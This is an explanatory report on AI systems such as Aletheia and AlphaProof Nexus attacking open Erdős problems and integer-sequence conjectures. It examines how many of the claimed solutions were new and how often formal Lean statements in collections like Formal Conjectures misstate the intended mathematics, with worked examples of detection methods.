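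This graph needs ℵ₁ colours only if it has more than ℵ₁ vertices. The team later learned from outside experts that Erdős had wanted a graph with exactly ℵ₁ vertices. He stated this condition in a 1982 paper and again in 1995, but omitted it from another 1995 paper. The site had accurately copied that version.

Problems are more likely to be solved when a misreading makes them easy, so the 50 out of 63 doesn't mean that about 80 per cent of Erdős problems are ambiguous or misstated. The 50 are about 7 per cent of the 700, but the share of problems open to misreading may be higher, because Aletheia may have misread others and failed to solve them.

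### What the 13 solutions were worth

The first version of the paper, from the end of January 2026, sorts the 13 like this:

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| First known solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| First known solution to one part | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Correct solution that people later found in the literature | 397, 659, 1089 |
| Published solution that Aletheia located | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

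That leaves five new results out of 700 problems. The team had once counted nine, but the number fell as they found earlier solutions. A revised version of the paper lists only two partial solutions as new.

The team's experts judged that none of the five was enough for a research paper, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from a published theorem. The team's favourite was Problem 1051, which asks whether 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … is always irrational when the whole numbers a₁, a₂, … increase at least as fast as c^(2ⁿ) for some c > 1. Aletheia proved that it is, and mathematicians working with AI systems later generalized the result in a separate paper. Feng and colleagues tentatively call Aletheia's proof an early example of an AI system solving a "slightly non-trivial" open problem on its own.

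Problem 654 shows that the wording mattered even among the 13. The problem is to determine whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, there must be a point whose distances to the others are nearly all different. Aletheia placed half the points on the vertical axis and half on the horizontal axis, arranged symmetrically around the centre. From any point on one axis, the points on the other axis come in pairs at equal distances, so no point has more than about 3n/4 different distances to the others. The answer to the question as worded on the site is therefore no. But in two earlier papers Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out Aletheia's arrangement. Aletheia also tried that version and got it wrong, so the team counted 654 as a partial solution.

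The rediscoveries were not much more impressive. Problem 397 was nearly the same as a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team. The answer to Problem 1089 was in a remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that Erdős had asked about it. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

### AlphaProof Nexus and 353 Lean statements

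Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, started from Lean statements instead of English ones. In early February 2026, they gave AlphaProof Nexus all 353 statements of open Erdős problems in Formal Conjectures.

The system starts with a Lean file in which `sorry` stands in for the proof. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. The full version can also pass smaller gaps to AlphaProof, and it keeps a pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look. When the problem is a yes-or-no question, the system must also choose the answer. A checker then confirms that the system hasn't changed the statement or added any axioms. The search stops if there is no proof after 3,000 rounds.

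AlphaProof Nexus proved nine of the 353 statements. Experts on the team then checked that each Lean statement matched the original conjecture. A version without AlphaProof or the pool later solved the same nine. The team didn't run it on the other 344 statements, so it might be able to solve some that the full version missed.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, plus about $60 for AlphaProof. Costs varied widely, and the second part of Problem 741 averaged less than $25. These figures are for the successful problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were solvable was itself a large expense. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or almost $12,000 for each statement proved. The true figure could easily be higher, because an unsuccessful search continues until it reaches the limit.

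### Nine statements, seven problems

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements solved by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus belong to only seven Erdős problems. Formal Conjectures often has several statements for one problem, covering its parts and variants. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reported that the system had solved "nine out of 353 open Erdős problems", and the abstract of the AlphaProof Nexus paper says the same.

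| Problem | What AlphaProof Nexus proved | Status according to Adamczewski and Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | A result about sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different | Resolved |
| 846 | A counterexample about points in the plane | Resolved |
| 125 | A certain set has lower density zero | Resolved |
| 26 | A weaker variant is false | Resolved, by a stronger result than necessary |
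| 741 | Both parts, on one reading of "density" | Marked solved, but one reading is still open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

Even a problem marked "resolved" may already have been within reach. An OpenAI model independently found the result for Problem 846, but people on the site noticed that it also follows from an argument in a 2024 paper by Christian Reiher, Vojtěch Rödl and Marcelo Sales.

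**What "density" means in Problems 125 and 741.** The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. If the share doesn't settle on one value, the set has no density in the ordinary sense. For example, the share of numbers with an odd number of digits is about 91 per cent at N = 999, 9 per cent at N = 9,999 and 91 per cent again at N = 99,999. The lower density is the smallest value that the share keeps returning to, here 1/11, and the upper density is the largest, here 10/11.

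Problem 125 comes from the same 1996 paper as the harder version of Problem 124. It concerns the numbers you can make by adding distinct powers of 3 and distinct powers of 4, with a 1 allowed from each. The fractions from Problem 124 add up to only 5/6 here, so there are gaps. For example, none of the numbers from 207 to 242 can be made.

AlphaProof Nexus showed that the gaps compound. When a power of 3 and a power of 4 are both very close to some number M, every number you can make is roughly M times a smaller such number, plus a remainder of at most about 5M/6. So for any N, if M is large enough and the powers are close enough together, the share of numbers up to M·N that you can make is at most about 5/6 of the share up to N. The system's proof uses a factor of 0.99 instead of 5/6. Repeating this step brings the share as close to zero as you like, so the lower density is zero. The upper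 density is still unknown.

The site originally used "density" in this problem and changed it to "lower density" after the system's first proof. The change makes little difference to the answer, because a set with lower density zero can't have positive ordinary density either.

The answer to Problem 741 depends on which definition of density is used. Suppose the sums of two numbers from a set A have positive density. Can you always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density? The system proved that the answer is no for ordinary density. Bloom then suggested that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the system proved that the answer is yes for that version. The question is still open for lower density.

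The proof for upper density divides the number line into blocks, each vastly longer than all the earlier ones together, and puts A's members in the two parts by alternating between them from block to block. At the end of a block, nearly all of A so far is in one part, so that part's sums are about as dense as A's. Upper density only requires this to happen infinitely often, and it does for both parts. This split does not work for lower density, because at the end of each block the other part's sums are a negligible share of the numbers up to that point.

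**Refuting a weaker form of Problem 26.** Erdős considered infinite sets of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity. He asked whether you can always add the same number k to every member of such a set so that almost every integer is divisible by at least one of the new numbers. Imre Ruzsa had already found a simple counterexample. The open statement in Formal Conjectures was a weaker variant by Gérald Tenenbaum, who asked whether you can always reach any given share of the integers below 100 per cent, such as 99 per cent, if you choose k to suit that share.

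Tenenbaum's claim is weaker than Erdős's, and so harder to refute, because a k that works for almost all integers also works for 99 per cent of them. In a counterexample to Erdős's claim, every k fails for some share of the integers, but that share could shrink towards zero as k grows, and Tenenbaum's claim would still be true. In a counterexample to Tenenbaum's claim, the share can't fall below some fixed positive level, so the counterexample also refutes Erdős's claim.

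AlphaProof Nexus constructed a set of integers such that, whichever k you add to its members, more than a quarter of all integers are divisible by none of the resulting numbers. It used the fact that you can prescribe a number's remainders for many primes at once. For instance, 53 + 1 is divisible by 3, 53 + 2 by 5 and 53 + 3 by 7, and larger numbers can extend this pattern to as many primes as you like. For each k, all but finitely many of the resulting numbers share a prime factor of at least 29, so together they divide at most 1/29 of the integers. The finitely many exceptions divide at most another 30 per cent, so the share divisible by none is actually at least about two thirds.

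It is fair to count this as a new result that also settles Erdős's question, but he didn't pose the variant, and his own question already had an answer.

Problem 12 asks how large a set can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members. For example, the set can't contain 3, 4 and 5, because 3 divides 4 + 5. AlphaProof Nexus settled two of the problem's three parts. It proved that, for all large N, such a set can have at least a constant times √N members up to N, and that for any ε > 0 it can have at least N^(1−ε) members up to N. The publicity called these "two questions that had been open for 56 years", but the second result implies the first. The third part, whether the reciprocals of such a set can add up to infinity, remains open.

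The construction is simple enough to check by hand. Put the members into narrow, widely separated blocks, and give each block its own odd prime. Every number in a block is divisible by that block's prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by the prime of any earlier block. Now take a member a and two larger members b and c:

- If all three are in the same block, b + c is more than 2a and less than 3a, so a doesn't divide it.
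- If b or c is in a later block, b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by the prime of a's block. That prime divides a but not b + c, so a doesn't divide b + c either.

The published proofs also ensure that no block contains three evenly spaced numbers, so that b + c never equals 2a. This is unnecessary because b and c are both larger than a. Feng and colleagues noticed similar overkill in Aletheia's solution to Problem 75. After Google DeepMind shared its proofs of the two parts of Problem 12, someone noticed that a small change to the original paper's construction would have answered both.

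AlphaProof Nexus solved only a variant of Problem 138. If you colour each number from 1 to N red or blue, and N is large enough, there will always be k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. The smallest such N is the van der Waerden number W(k), and the main problem is about how fast W(k) grows. The variant is about whether the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit. AlphaProof Nexus proved that it does by showing that the difference is always at least k.

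To see why, colour the numbers up to W(k) − 1 red or blue so that no k evenly spaced numbers share a colour, then add k more numbers one at a time. Colour each new number red unless that would give k + 1 evenly spaced red numbers, in which case colour it blue. This fails at a number n only if n would extend both a sequence of k red numbers with spacing r and a sequence of k blue numbers with spacing b. Each of these sequences must include one of the newly added numbers, so r and b are both less than k. But then n − r·b belongs to both sequences and would have to be both red and blue.

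The argument is neat, and Bloom asked how far it extends to more colours, but it gives a weak estimate of W(k). Since W(3) is 9, the result implies that W(4) is at least 12, while the actual value is 35.

### 492 conjectures about integer sequences

The second Lean run used the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of sequences and their properties. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures from it and had Gemini choose 500 that looked interesting and suitable for automated proof but weren't famous, then translate them into Lean. Eight dropped out because of a Lean update, and AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the remaining 492.

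Human reviewers check the statements in Formal Conjectures, but nobody had reviewed these beforehand. Instead, AlphaProof Nexus first had to prove that each Lean definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. This tests the definition well but doesn't test the conjecture. For example, a correct definition of the primes gives 2, 3, 5, 7, so it would pass even if the file stated the twin prime conjecture with an arrow in place of "and".

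People therefore reviewed the completed proofs, and the 44 are those they found to have a correct statement and a new result. The paper's main text doesn't give the number that failed this review, so you can't tell from the 44 how often Lean accepted a proof of a flawed statement. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe the conjectures as "of uncertain mathematical significance", so the higher success rate may partly reflect easier questions.

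### Comparing the runs

| | Aletheia, Erdős problems | AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus, integer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 700 | 353 | 492 |
| Who chose them | Nobody: all those marked open | Nobody: all those available in Lean | Gemini |
| Reported successes | 13, of which 5 new | 9 | 44 |
| Success rate | 1.9% (0.7% new) | 2.5% | 8.9% |

These rates don't show whether it is better to work in Lean or in ordinary language. The systems used different models and were run two months apart on different collections of problems. The 353 statements were the ones that volunteers had managed to write in Lean, so that collection favours problems that suit Lean. None of the seven problems that AlphaProof Nexus worked out in whole or part is among Aletheia's 13, though most of the seven were presumably on Aletheia's list.

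The runs show that Lean saves people from reading many flawed proofs. Aletheia's verifier let through 137 flawed solutions, more than twice the number of correct ones, and mathematicians had to find the errors. AlphaProof Nexus also produced many bad arguments. In some unfinished proofs it moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step, and in others it relied on "established" results that did not exist. Lean rejected all of these automatically.

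Using Lean didn't prevent the team from misreading a problem, however. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list is to determine whether two classes of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team he had meant complex-valued ones. The team found a likely counterexample for that version by numerical search, and the system proved that it works.

Both success rates could be underestimates. Aletheia's verifier may have rejected correct solutions among the 488 that nobody graded, and AlphaProof Nexus might have solved more with a larger budget. The rates for Erdős problems may also overstate how much new mathematics the systems produced, since the teams could have missed earlier solutions. Most of the people who checked the AlphaProof Nexus results were part of the project. One of them, Gergely Bérczi, both picked suitable problems and validated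 the solutions, according to Aarhus University. Bloom's more independent reading changes the count from nine problems to four clear resolutions, one that depends on a definition, and two problems still open.

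## How common are flawed statements in collections of formal conjectures?

An audit of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, the collection that supplied the 353 Erdős statements for AlphaProof Nexus, found that 14 didn't match the mathematics they were supposed to express. This is the best available estimate of the collection's error rate, but none of the 100 was an open problem, so the audit doesn't directly measure the error rate among the conjectures that AI companies announce they have solved.

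### What the repository contains

Formal Conjectures has grown quickly since its release. Firsching (2025), in *The Formal Conjectures repo*, counted 448 open conjectures and 334 solved problems from 43 contributors. The later totals come from the May and November 2026 versions of *Formal Conjectures*:

| | 2025 talk | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research problems | 448 | 1,029 | 1,642 |
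| Solved research problems | 334 | 836 | 2,923 |
| Supporting statements | not given | 750 | 2,994 |
| Total | not given | 2,615 | 7,559 |

The supporting statements are textbook results, basic lemmas about new definitions, and tests. A test is a simple fact that should hold if a definition is right, such as "7 is prime" for a definition of the primes. Most of the growth since May has been in solved problems and supporting statements, so open problems have fallen from 39 to 22 per cent of the total.

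These counts are of Lean statements, and one problem can have several, because the maintainers encourage people to add alternative versions when a source is ambiguous. In May, half of the statements (1,318) came from the Erdős Problems site, 476 from Wikipedia and 175 from Ben Green's list. The rest came from research papers, a list of open problems in quantum information, the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and other collections. Number theory and combinatorics are the most common subjects. According to Firsching, most of the early statements needed few definitions beyond Mathlib's. That leaves less room for error than in a field where the translator has to write the definitions first.

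Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most submissions are now AI-assisted. A human reviewer must still approve each one, so the 14 flawed statements in the audit had all passed review. The audit does not show whether AI assistance has made errors more or less common. Its sample comes from a version of the repository from May or earlier, and about two thirds of the current statements were added later.

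### The 291 corrections

*Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 misformalizations that the maintainers have corrected:

| Where the fault lay | Type | Corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | 48% |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | 3% |
| Underspecified source | Implicit convention | 23 | 8% |
| Source error | Reporting | 15 | 5% |
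| Source error | Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% |

Translation errors make up 87 per cent of the total. Unfamiliarity with Lean could explain many of the 112 syntactic and semantic errors, such as a forgotten zero or a misplaced parenthesis, but it is a weaker explanation for the 140 misrepresentations, such as dropped hypotheses.

Dividing 291 by the size of the repository does not give a reliable error rate. The result is 4 per cent with November's 7,559 statements and 11 per cent with May's 2,615. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, report 511 merged corrections and 3,604 statements as of 2 October 2026, which gives 14 per cent. This matches the audit's figure only by coincidence.

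The counts are hard to reconcile. The figure of 291 is presumably older than the figure of 511, or based on a narrower definition. Either the repository doubled in the six weeks after 2 October, or the two papers count statements differently.

Even with reliable totals, the ratio of corrections to statements wouldn't show how common flawed statements are. It would include statements that have since been fixed and miss flaws that nobody has noticed. One correction to a shared definition, like the one for polynomial growth, can repair many theorems, while a single problem can need several corrections, as Problem 978 did. At least one of the errors, in Problem 918, was in a draft. The number of corrections also rises when more people look for errors, so a neglected collection would seem to have fewer flaws than a carefully maintained one.

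The share of source errors is probably also higher than the 5 or 6 per cent in the table, because these errors are harder to notice than translation errors.

### The audit of 100 statements

An audit avoids most of these difficulties because it starts from a fixed sample and checks every statement in it. *Formal Conjectures* has four frozen sets of 100 statements each, so that people can compare AI systems on the same problems. The audited set is a random sample of everything not marked open. It contains 50 solved research problems, 34 tests, 9 basic lemmas and 7 textbook results. (The May version of the paper described it as a sample of solved research problems only.)

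The 14 unfaithful statements divide like this:

- Seven had a different meaning from the original but were no easier.
- Four were unprovable.
- Three were weaker than the original.

With a sample of only 100 statements, sampling error alone makes the estimate imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of flawed statements, among those eligible for the sample, runs from about 9 to 22 per cent.

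The 14 is also a lower bound for the sample itself, because auditors can count only the errors they recognize. Even careful readers can miss many errors. For *ReForm* (2025), two experts independently labelled whether Lean statements were consistent with the original problems in two older collections, miniF2F (competition problems) and ProofNet (university textbook exercises). *Fyan* (2026) rechecked 300 of these statements and changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent and none the other way. Its strict criterion may explain some of the difference. Carelessness alone probably doesn't, because you would expect it to produce at least a few changes in both directions.

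The mix of statements probably lowers the figure as well, because some already have proofs and so can't be unprovable. In May, 39 per cent of the statements that weren't marked open had a complete Lean proof in the repository, including most of the tests and basic lemmas. If the sample had the same share of proofs, the four unprovable statements were among about 61 without one, which raises the rate from 4 per cent to about 7.

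Formal statements of open problems may be flawed even more often. When somebody formalizes a known proof, a missing hypothesis tends to show up at the step that needs it, but an open conjecture doesn't get this test until somebody solves it. However, AI systems have repeatedly tried to solve the open statements, which has exposed many errors. Nobody has published a comparable audit of the open statements in the repository, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

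The flaws have a modest effect on test scores. Four statements are unprovable, so the highest possible score is 96 out of 100, and three weakened statements could add at most three points to a score. The best system in the May version of the paper scored 66. The maintainers never change a frozen version, so that its results stay comparable, and they put corrections in the next version.

### Open problems that weren't open

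Another frozen set is a random sample of 100 statements marked open. As of May, no tested system had proved any of them. According to the paper, this was true "by definition" when the set was frozen, because the maintainers reclassify any problem with a known solution.

By November they had reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Three of these already had solutions in the literature when they were labeled "open". The other 14 were presumably solved afterward. Three in 100 is again a minimum, since a more thorough search might find old solutions to some of the remaining 83.

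The label matters when people use the set to test whether models can produce new mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* describes its open problems as a "zero-contamination testbed", meaning that no model can have seen the answers in training, but a model could have seen the answers to those three problems.

Even when few problems are wrongly labelled, they can account for a large share of the successes. In the Aletheia run, only about 1 per cent of the 700 problems were found to have published solutions, but these made up 8 of the 13 successes.

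### Errors that provers don't expose

Firsching gives a simple rule for finding misformalizations: if an AI prover can easily prove a statement or its opposite, the statement is probably wrong. The rule works well for some errors and can't detect others. The twin prime conjecture, with its primes p and p + 2, shows the difference. Suppose a careless translator wrote one of these instead:

| What must be prime, for infinitely many p | Effect of the error | What a prover would find |
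|---|---|---|
| p | Far easier | A proof, known since Euclid |
| p, p + 2 and p + 4 | False | A disproof, because one of the three is always divisible by 3 |
| p and p + 4 | A different open problem | Nothing |
| p, p + 2 and p + 6 | At least as hard | Nothing |

The first serious attempt at a proof would expose the first two errors. The last two could stay in the repository for years, because a failed attempt wouldn't reveal that the problem was the wrong one. Seven of the 14 flawed statements in the audit had errors of this kind, which change a problem's meaning without making it easier.

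This makes past corrections a poor guide to the remaining errors. Each run of an AI prover removes some of the statements that are too easy or plainly false, and leaves the others. If 7 per cent of the 353 statements given to AlphaProof Nexus had been weakened or unprovable, as in the audit, about 25 would have been flawed. Yet AlphaProof Nexus proved nine statements, and the project's experts accepted all of them as faithful. The audit's rate may not apply to open problems. But Google DeepMind had been using provers to look for misformalizations since 2025, so it had probably already found most of the easy ones.

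A statement with a changed meaning does no harm until a stronger system proves it. By then, earlier systems have tried and failed to prove it, so it has a reputation for being difficult. People may take that as evidence that the new proof is important, although nobody has worked on the intended problem.

### Other collections

Browning and colleagues checked statements that are closer to research mathematics than most of the audited sample. Over ten months, they stated by hand in Lean the main theorems of 50 recent papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They chose mainly papers whose theorems were easiest to state with Mathlib. After mathematicians with Lean experience had reviewed every statement in depth, the team made three passes with AI models to look for errors.

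The models found no mathematically significant errors in 32 of the 50. In 11, they found mistakes in the Lean code. In the other seven, the Lean statement matched the paper, but the paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed to be true. The team corrected all of these before releasing the collection in August 2026.

The 11 mistakes amount to 22 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in Formal Conjectures, but the two audits measure different things. The *Annals* figure covers errors that human reviewers missed before release, in long statements full of specialized definitions. The Formal Conjectures figure covers statements that were already public, a third of which were simple tests. Still, the comparison suggests that expert review alone isn't enough, even when the reviewers are good and have plenty of time.

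Nobody has reported another misformalization in the *Annals* collection since its release. By 2 October, people had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems. Those 40 formal statements are therefore provable, but some could still be weaker than the theorems they are meant to express.

The gaps in the papers are nearly all trivial. One theorem by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao omits the condition that a set be non-empty. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials is false as printed for degree 2. Another paper bounds a positive quantity by an expression containing log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1. Human reviewers had already found slips in two more papers, including a definition with "least" instead of "greatest". Of the 50 papers, 9 had at least one slip in the published statement.

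Of the 18 problems the AI models found, 7 (39 per cent) were faults in the source. Among the 291 corrections to Formal Conjectures, the share is 13 per cent, even counting unstated conventions. One likely reason is that the models could compare the Lean with the whole paper, while someone checking an Erdős problem often has only a sentence or two from a website, which may itself be a rewording. This also suggests that the table of corrections understates faults in the source.

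Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found far more discrepancies in a collection of easier problems. They reviewed all 488 competition problems in miniF2F by hand and found that the Lean and English statements disagreed in more than half. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 of the originals (about 3 per cent) were unprovable, but many simplified the problem. For example, where students in the competition had to find a number, the Lean statement often supplied it and required only a proof.

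Ospanov and colleagues counted any mismatch between the English and formal statements, including mistakes in the English and formal statements that gave away an answer the English didn't. Their "more than half" therefore doesn't mean that miniF2F was several times worse than Formal Conjectures by the same standard. Formal Conjectures has a separate placeholder for the answer, which prevents the second kind of mismatch.

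The simplifications raised scores substantially. In one test, one AI system translated the problems in miniF2F's test half into Lean and another tried to prove them. Together they succeeded on 77.5 per cent of the problems, but the score fell to 49.2 per cent when Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for theorems that were much simpler than the original competition problem.

They also found that the choice of judge can matter more than the quality of the translations. An automated judge rated 97.5 per cent of one system's translations of the same problems as correct, while human reviewers accepted only 62.7 per cent. In the *Annals* audit, newer AI models found errors that people had missed, but human mathematicians made the final decision on the models' suggestions.

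*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which ran automatic checks on about 10,000 statements from 13 versions of five Lean collections. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. A typical warning is that a statement divides by something the checker can't show to be non-zero. Many of these are harmless, since the condition may follow from a definition elsewhere. In 398 cases, the checks established a definite fault, such as a counterexample or a set of hypotheses that nothing can satisfy. More than half of the 398 came from one collection, ProverBench, mainly because its files added assumptions as axioms.

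Neither number is an error rate, because the survey counts several copies of the same collection separately and one statement can trigger several warnings. The checks also don't test whether a statement matches the English, so they would miss the change from p + 2 to p + 4. They are good at finding faults that make a statement impossible to prove. A score alone can't distinguish such a statement from a difficult one.

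Correcting flawed statements can raise or lower an AI prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, none of which two AI provers had solved. After the corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The same team also compared the original ProofNet with a version in which people had repaired weakened statements, and the provers did worse on the repaired version. A collection with both kinds of error can therefore produce a plausible overall score, because the impossible statements offset the easy ones.

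## How were the flawed statements caught?

Most of the errors described so far were found when someone read a statement closely or an AI system proved or disproved it too easily. The people who write and maintain Lean statements now also use checks that don't depend on anyone announcing a solution. Some of these checks find only statements that are too easy, some test only definitions, and most need an expert to interpret the result.

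### Expert reading after a claim

After the claim about Problem 124, Buzzard's questions in Nguyễn's thread and Bloom's knowledge of Erdős's papers exposed the easier version within hours.

The forum on the Erdős Problems site lets people do this kind of reading quickly. In early November 2025, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn posted an argument, worked out without AI, about a 1981 problem on squarefree numbers. Quanta Magazine recounts that Tao claimed later that day to have found a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him in the discussion that the argument was correct. The episode didn't involve a Lean statement, but it shows how quickly the forum can test a claim and that an expert's first objection can be wrong.

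Readers also look at the length of the proof. If specialists have tried a problem and failed, it probably doesn't have a five-line solution, so a very short proof suggests that the statement is too weak or that no specialist ever tried. Readers can't tell which from the length alone. The short proof of Problem 481, for example, didn't come from a weakened statement. A long proof doesn't show that the statement is right either, because a flawed statement can also be hard to prove.

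This method usually starts when someone claims a solution, so a flawed statement can go unread until then. It also depends on the right person being available. When AlphaProof Nexus solved the wrong version of Problem 57 on Green's list, Green himself explained which functions he had meant.

### Attempts to prove and disprove each statement

An AI prover can test statements that nobody has claimed to solve. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and to disprove the statements in the repository, and now also runs on new submissions before the maintainers accept them. Under Firsching's rule, an easy proof or disproof suggests a misformalization. For example, AlphaProof exposed a flaw in the draft of Problem 918 by finding a trivial solution, and Aristotle exposed the error in Problem 480 in a similar way.

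Alexeev wrote in December 2025 that AlphaProof's counterexamples had often led people to change the problem. Partly for that reason, none of the Lean solutions then on the Erdős Problems site came from AlphaProof.

Flawed statements make up a larger share of a prover's successes when the problems are hard. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports results for a small prover, Gobble-Prover-4B, on statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had written in Lean. On MATH-500, a set of mostly easier competition problems, the prover proved 46 per cent of the statements, and an automatic check flagged about a tenth of the proved statements as unfaithful. On the harder 2024 AIME competition, it proved only 18 per cent, and the check flagged three quarters of the proved statements. The flagged share was 87.5 per cent for the 2025 competition and 50 per cent for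 2026, though the prover proved very few statements in either year.

An unexpected result can also be a discovery. Firsching describes how AlphaProof used the numbers 10,003 and 10,005 to disprove a remark attached to Problem 730. The binomial coefficients "20,006 choose 10,003" and "20,010 choose 10,005" have the same set of prime factors, which can be checked with Kummer's theorem on carries. Alexeev counts this as a contribution to knowledge of the problem. Somebody therefore has to decide whether each result exposes an error in the formal statement or is new mathematics. This gets harder as provers improve, because a proof of a supposedly hard statement becomes less surprising.

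The method can't expose an error that leaves a problem hard, as in the altered versions of the twin prime conjecture. It can miss even false statements. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 audited statements in any of its runs, although the audit found four that nobody can prove as written.

In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a less intensive version of this method misses. Their tool runs three automatic tests on a statement. It searches for a counterexample, tries to show that the hypotheses contradict each other, and drops each hypothesis in turn to see whether the theorem still holds. They ran it on 1,527 statements already labeled for faithfulness, most of them textbook exercises that AI models had translated.

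Tests for counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements, only two of which were labelled "faithful". Both were false for n = 0, so their labels may have been wrong. Testing for unnecessary hypotheses as well raised the number of flags to 85, of which 75 were correct. But the tests found only 5 to 8 per cent of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were true and consistent but, in the paper's words, "about the wrong thing".

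### Tests and known cases

Formal Conjectures has 2,144 tests of its definitions and 608 basic lemmas about them, which together make up 36 per cent of its statements. About 98 per cent of the tests have a proof in the repository.

A test without a proof gives no protection. In the thread that Firsching opened in 2025, Kontorovich pointed out that the entry on Ramanujan's tau function left the value τ(2) = −24 as a `sorry`. The entry defined the function through an infinite product, as textbooks do, and he wondered how easy it was to compute values that way. Gemini had suggested a finite version in which τ(n) is the coefficient of xⁿ in

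x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴ … (1 − xⁿ⁻¹)²⁴.

For n = 2 this is x(1 − x)²⁴, and the coefficient of x² is −24. Other contributors proposed keeping the textbook definition and proving that the finite definition agrees with it, which would make the values easy to test.

Known theorems can test a definition too. Firsching explained that the repository includes solved variants of open problems partly to test the definitions they share. Another maintainer, Paul Lezeau, recommended proving that one conjecture implies another. For example, the Bateman–Horn conjecture should imply Schinzel's Hypothesis H, a weaker conjecture. If the proof of that implication fails in Lean, at least one of the two statements may be wrong.

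*Formal Conjectures* shows corrected definitions without naming the test that exposed each error. An author who sees a test fail will often fix the definition before anyone else reads it, so many catches probably go unrecorded. A test lemma such as "the whole numbers have polynomial growth" would have been impossible to prove under the faulty definition of polynomial growth, which only finite groups satisfied. In a similar, documented case, Alexeev found the missing hypothesis in Problem 56 when he tried to formalize a known result.

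### One statement through both methods

A number is perfect if its divisors, leaving out the number itself, add up to it. For example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Nobody has ever found an odd perfect number, and an old conjecture says that none exists. Here is a faulty Lean version, invented for illustration:

```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

theorem no_odd_perfect (n : ℕ) (h : Odd n) : ¬ IsPerfect n := by
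  sorry
```

The definition mistakenly uses Mathlib's `divisors`, which includes n itself. A prover disproves the theorem with n = 1, whose only divisor is 1. The contributor might take this for a forgotten edge case and add the hypothesis `1 < n`. The prover then proves the new theorem in a few lines, because any n above 1 has both 1 and n as divisors, and these add up to more than n. The definition therefore excludes every number above 1, odd or even.

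Testing the definition on 6 would have shown this sooner. The lemma `IsPerfect 6` fails because `divisors` includes 6 itself, and 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Using `properDivisors`, which leaves out n, fixes this. A second test, that 0 is not perfect, still fails because Lean gives 0 no proper divisors and an empty sum is 0. This doesn't affect a conjecture about odd numbers, but it could introduce an error into another theorem that uses the same definition.

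Now suppose the definition is right and the error is in the theorem:

| Version of the theorem | What a prover finds | Test that 6 is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| All divisors counted | Disproof, n = 1 | Fails |
| All divisors counted, with n > 1 | Short proof | Fails |
| Correct definition, but only for multiples of 3 | Nothing | Passes |
| Correct definition, but sums of n + 1 ruled out as well | Nothing | Passes |
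| The intended conjecture | Nothing | Passes |

The last three are open problems, so neither method can tell them apart. The only way to find the error is to compare the Lean statement with the English one.

### Comparison by language models

A language model can make that comparison in seconds. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on statements from university textbooks. Aristotle translated 60 of them into Lean, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded the translations from 0 to 10. A translation passed if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9. Three mathematical reviewers then graded the same translations without seeing the models' grades.

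The rule agreed with the majority of the reviewers in 54 of 59 cases (one translation was missing). Six of the 59 translations hadn't compiled, so the models decided only the other 53, and they agreed with the reviewers on 48 of those. The reviewers agreed with the models on 44 of the 46 translations the models accepted, but on only 4 of the 7 they rejected.

The reviewers also disagreed. Depending on the pair, two reviewers gave the same verdict in 76 to 91 per cent of cases. One disputed translation, from another system in the study, stated that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. On paper, mentioning inverses implies that every matrix in the set has one. But when a matrix has no inverse, Mathlib sets its inverse to the junk value 0, so in Lean the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions without containing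 the identity. One model gave the translation full marks and the other gave it 6, while the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

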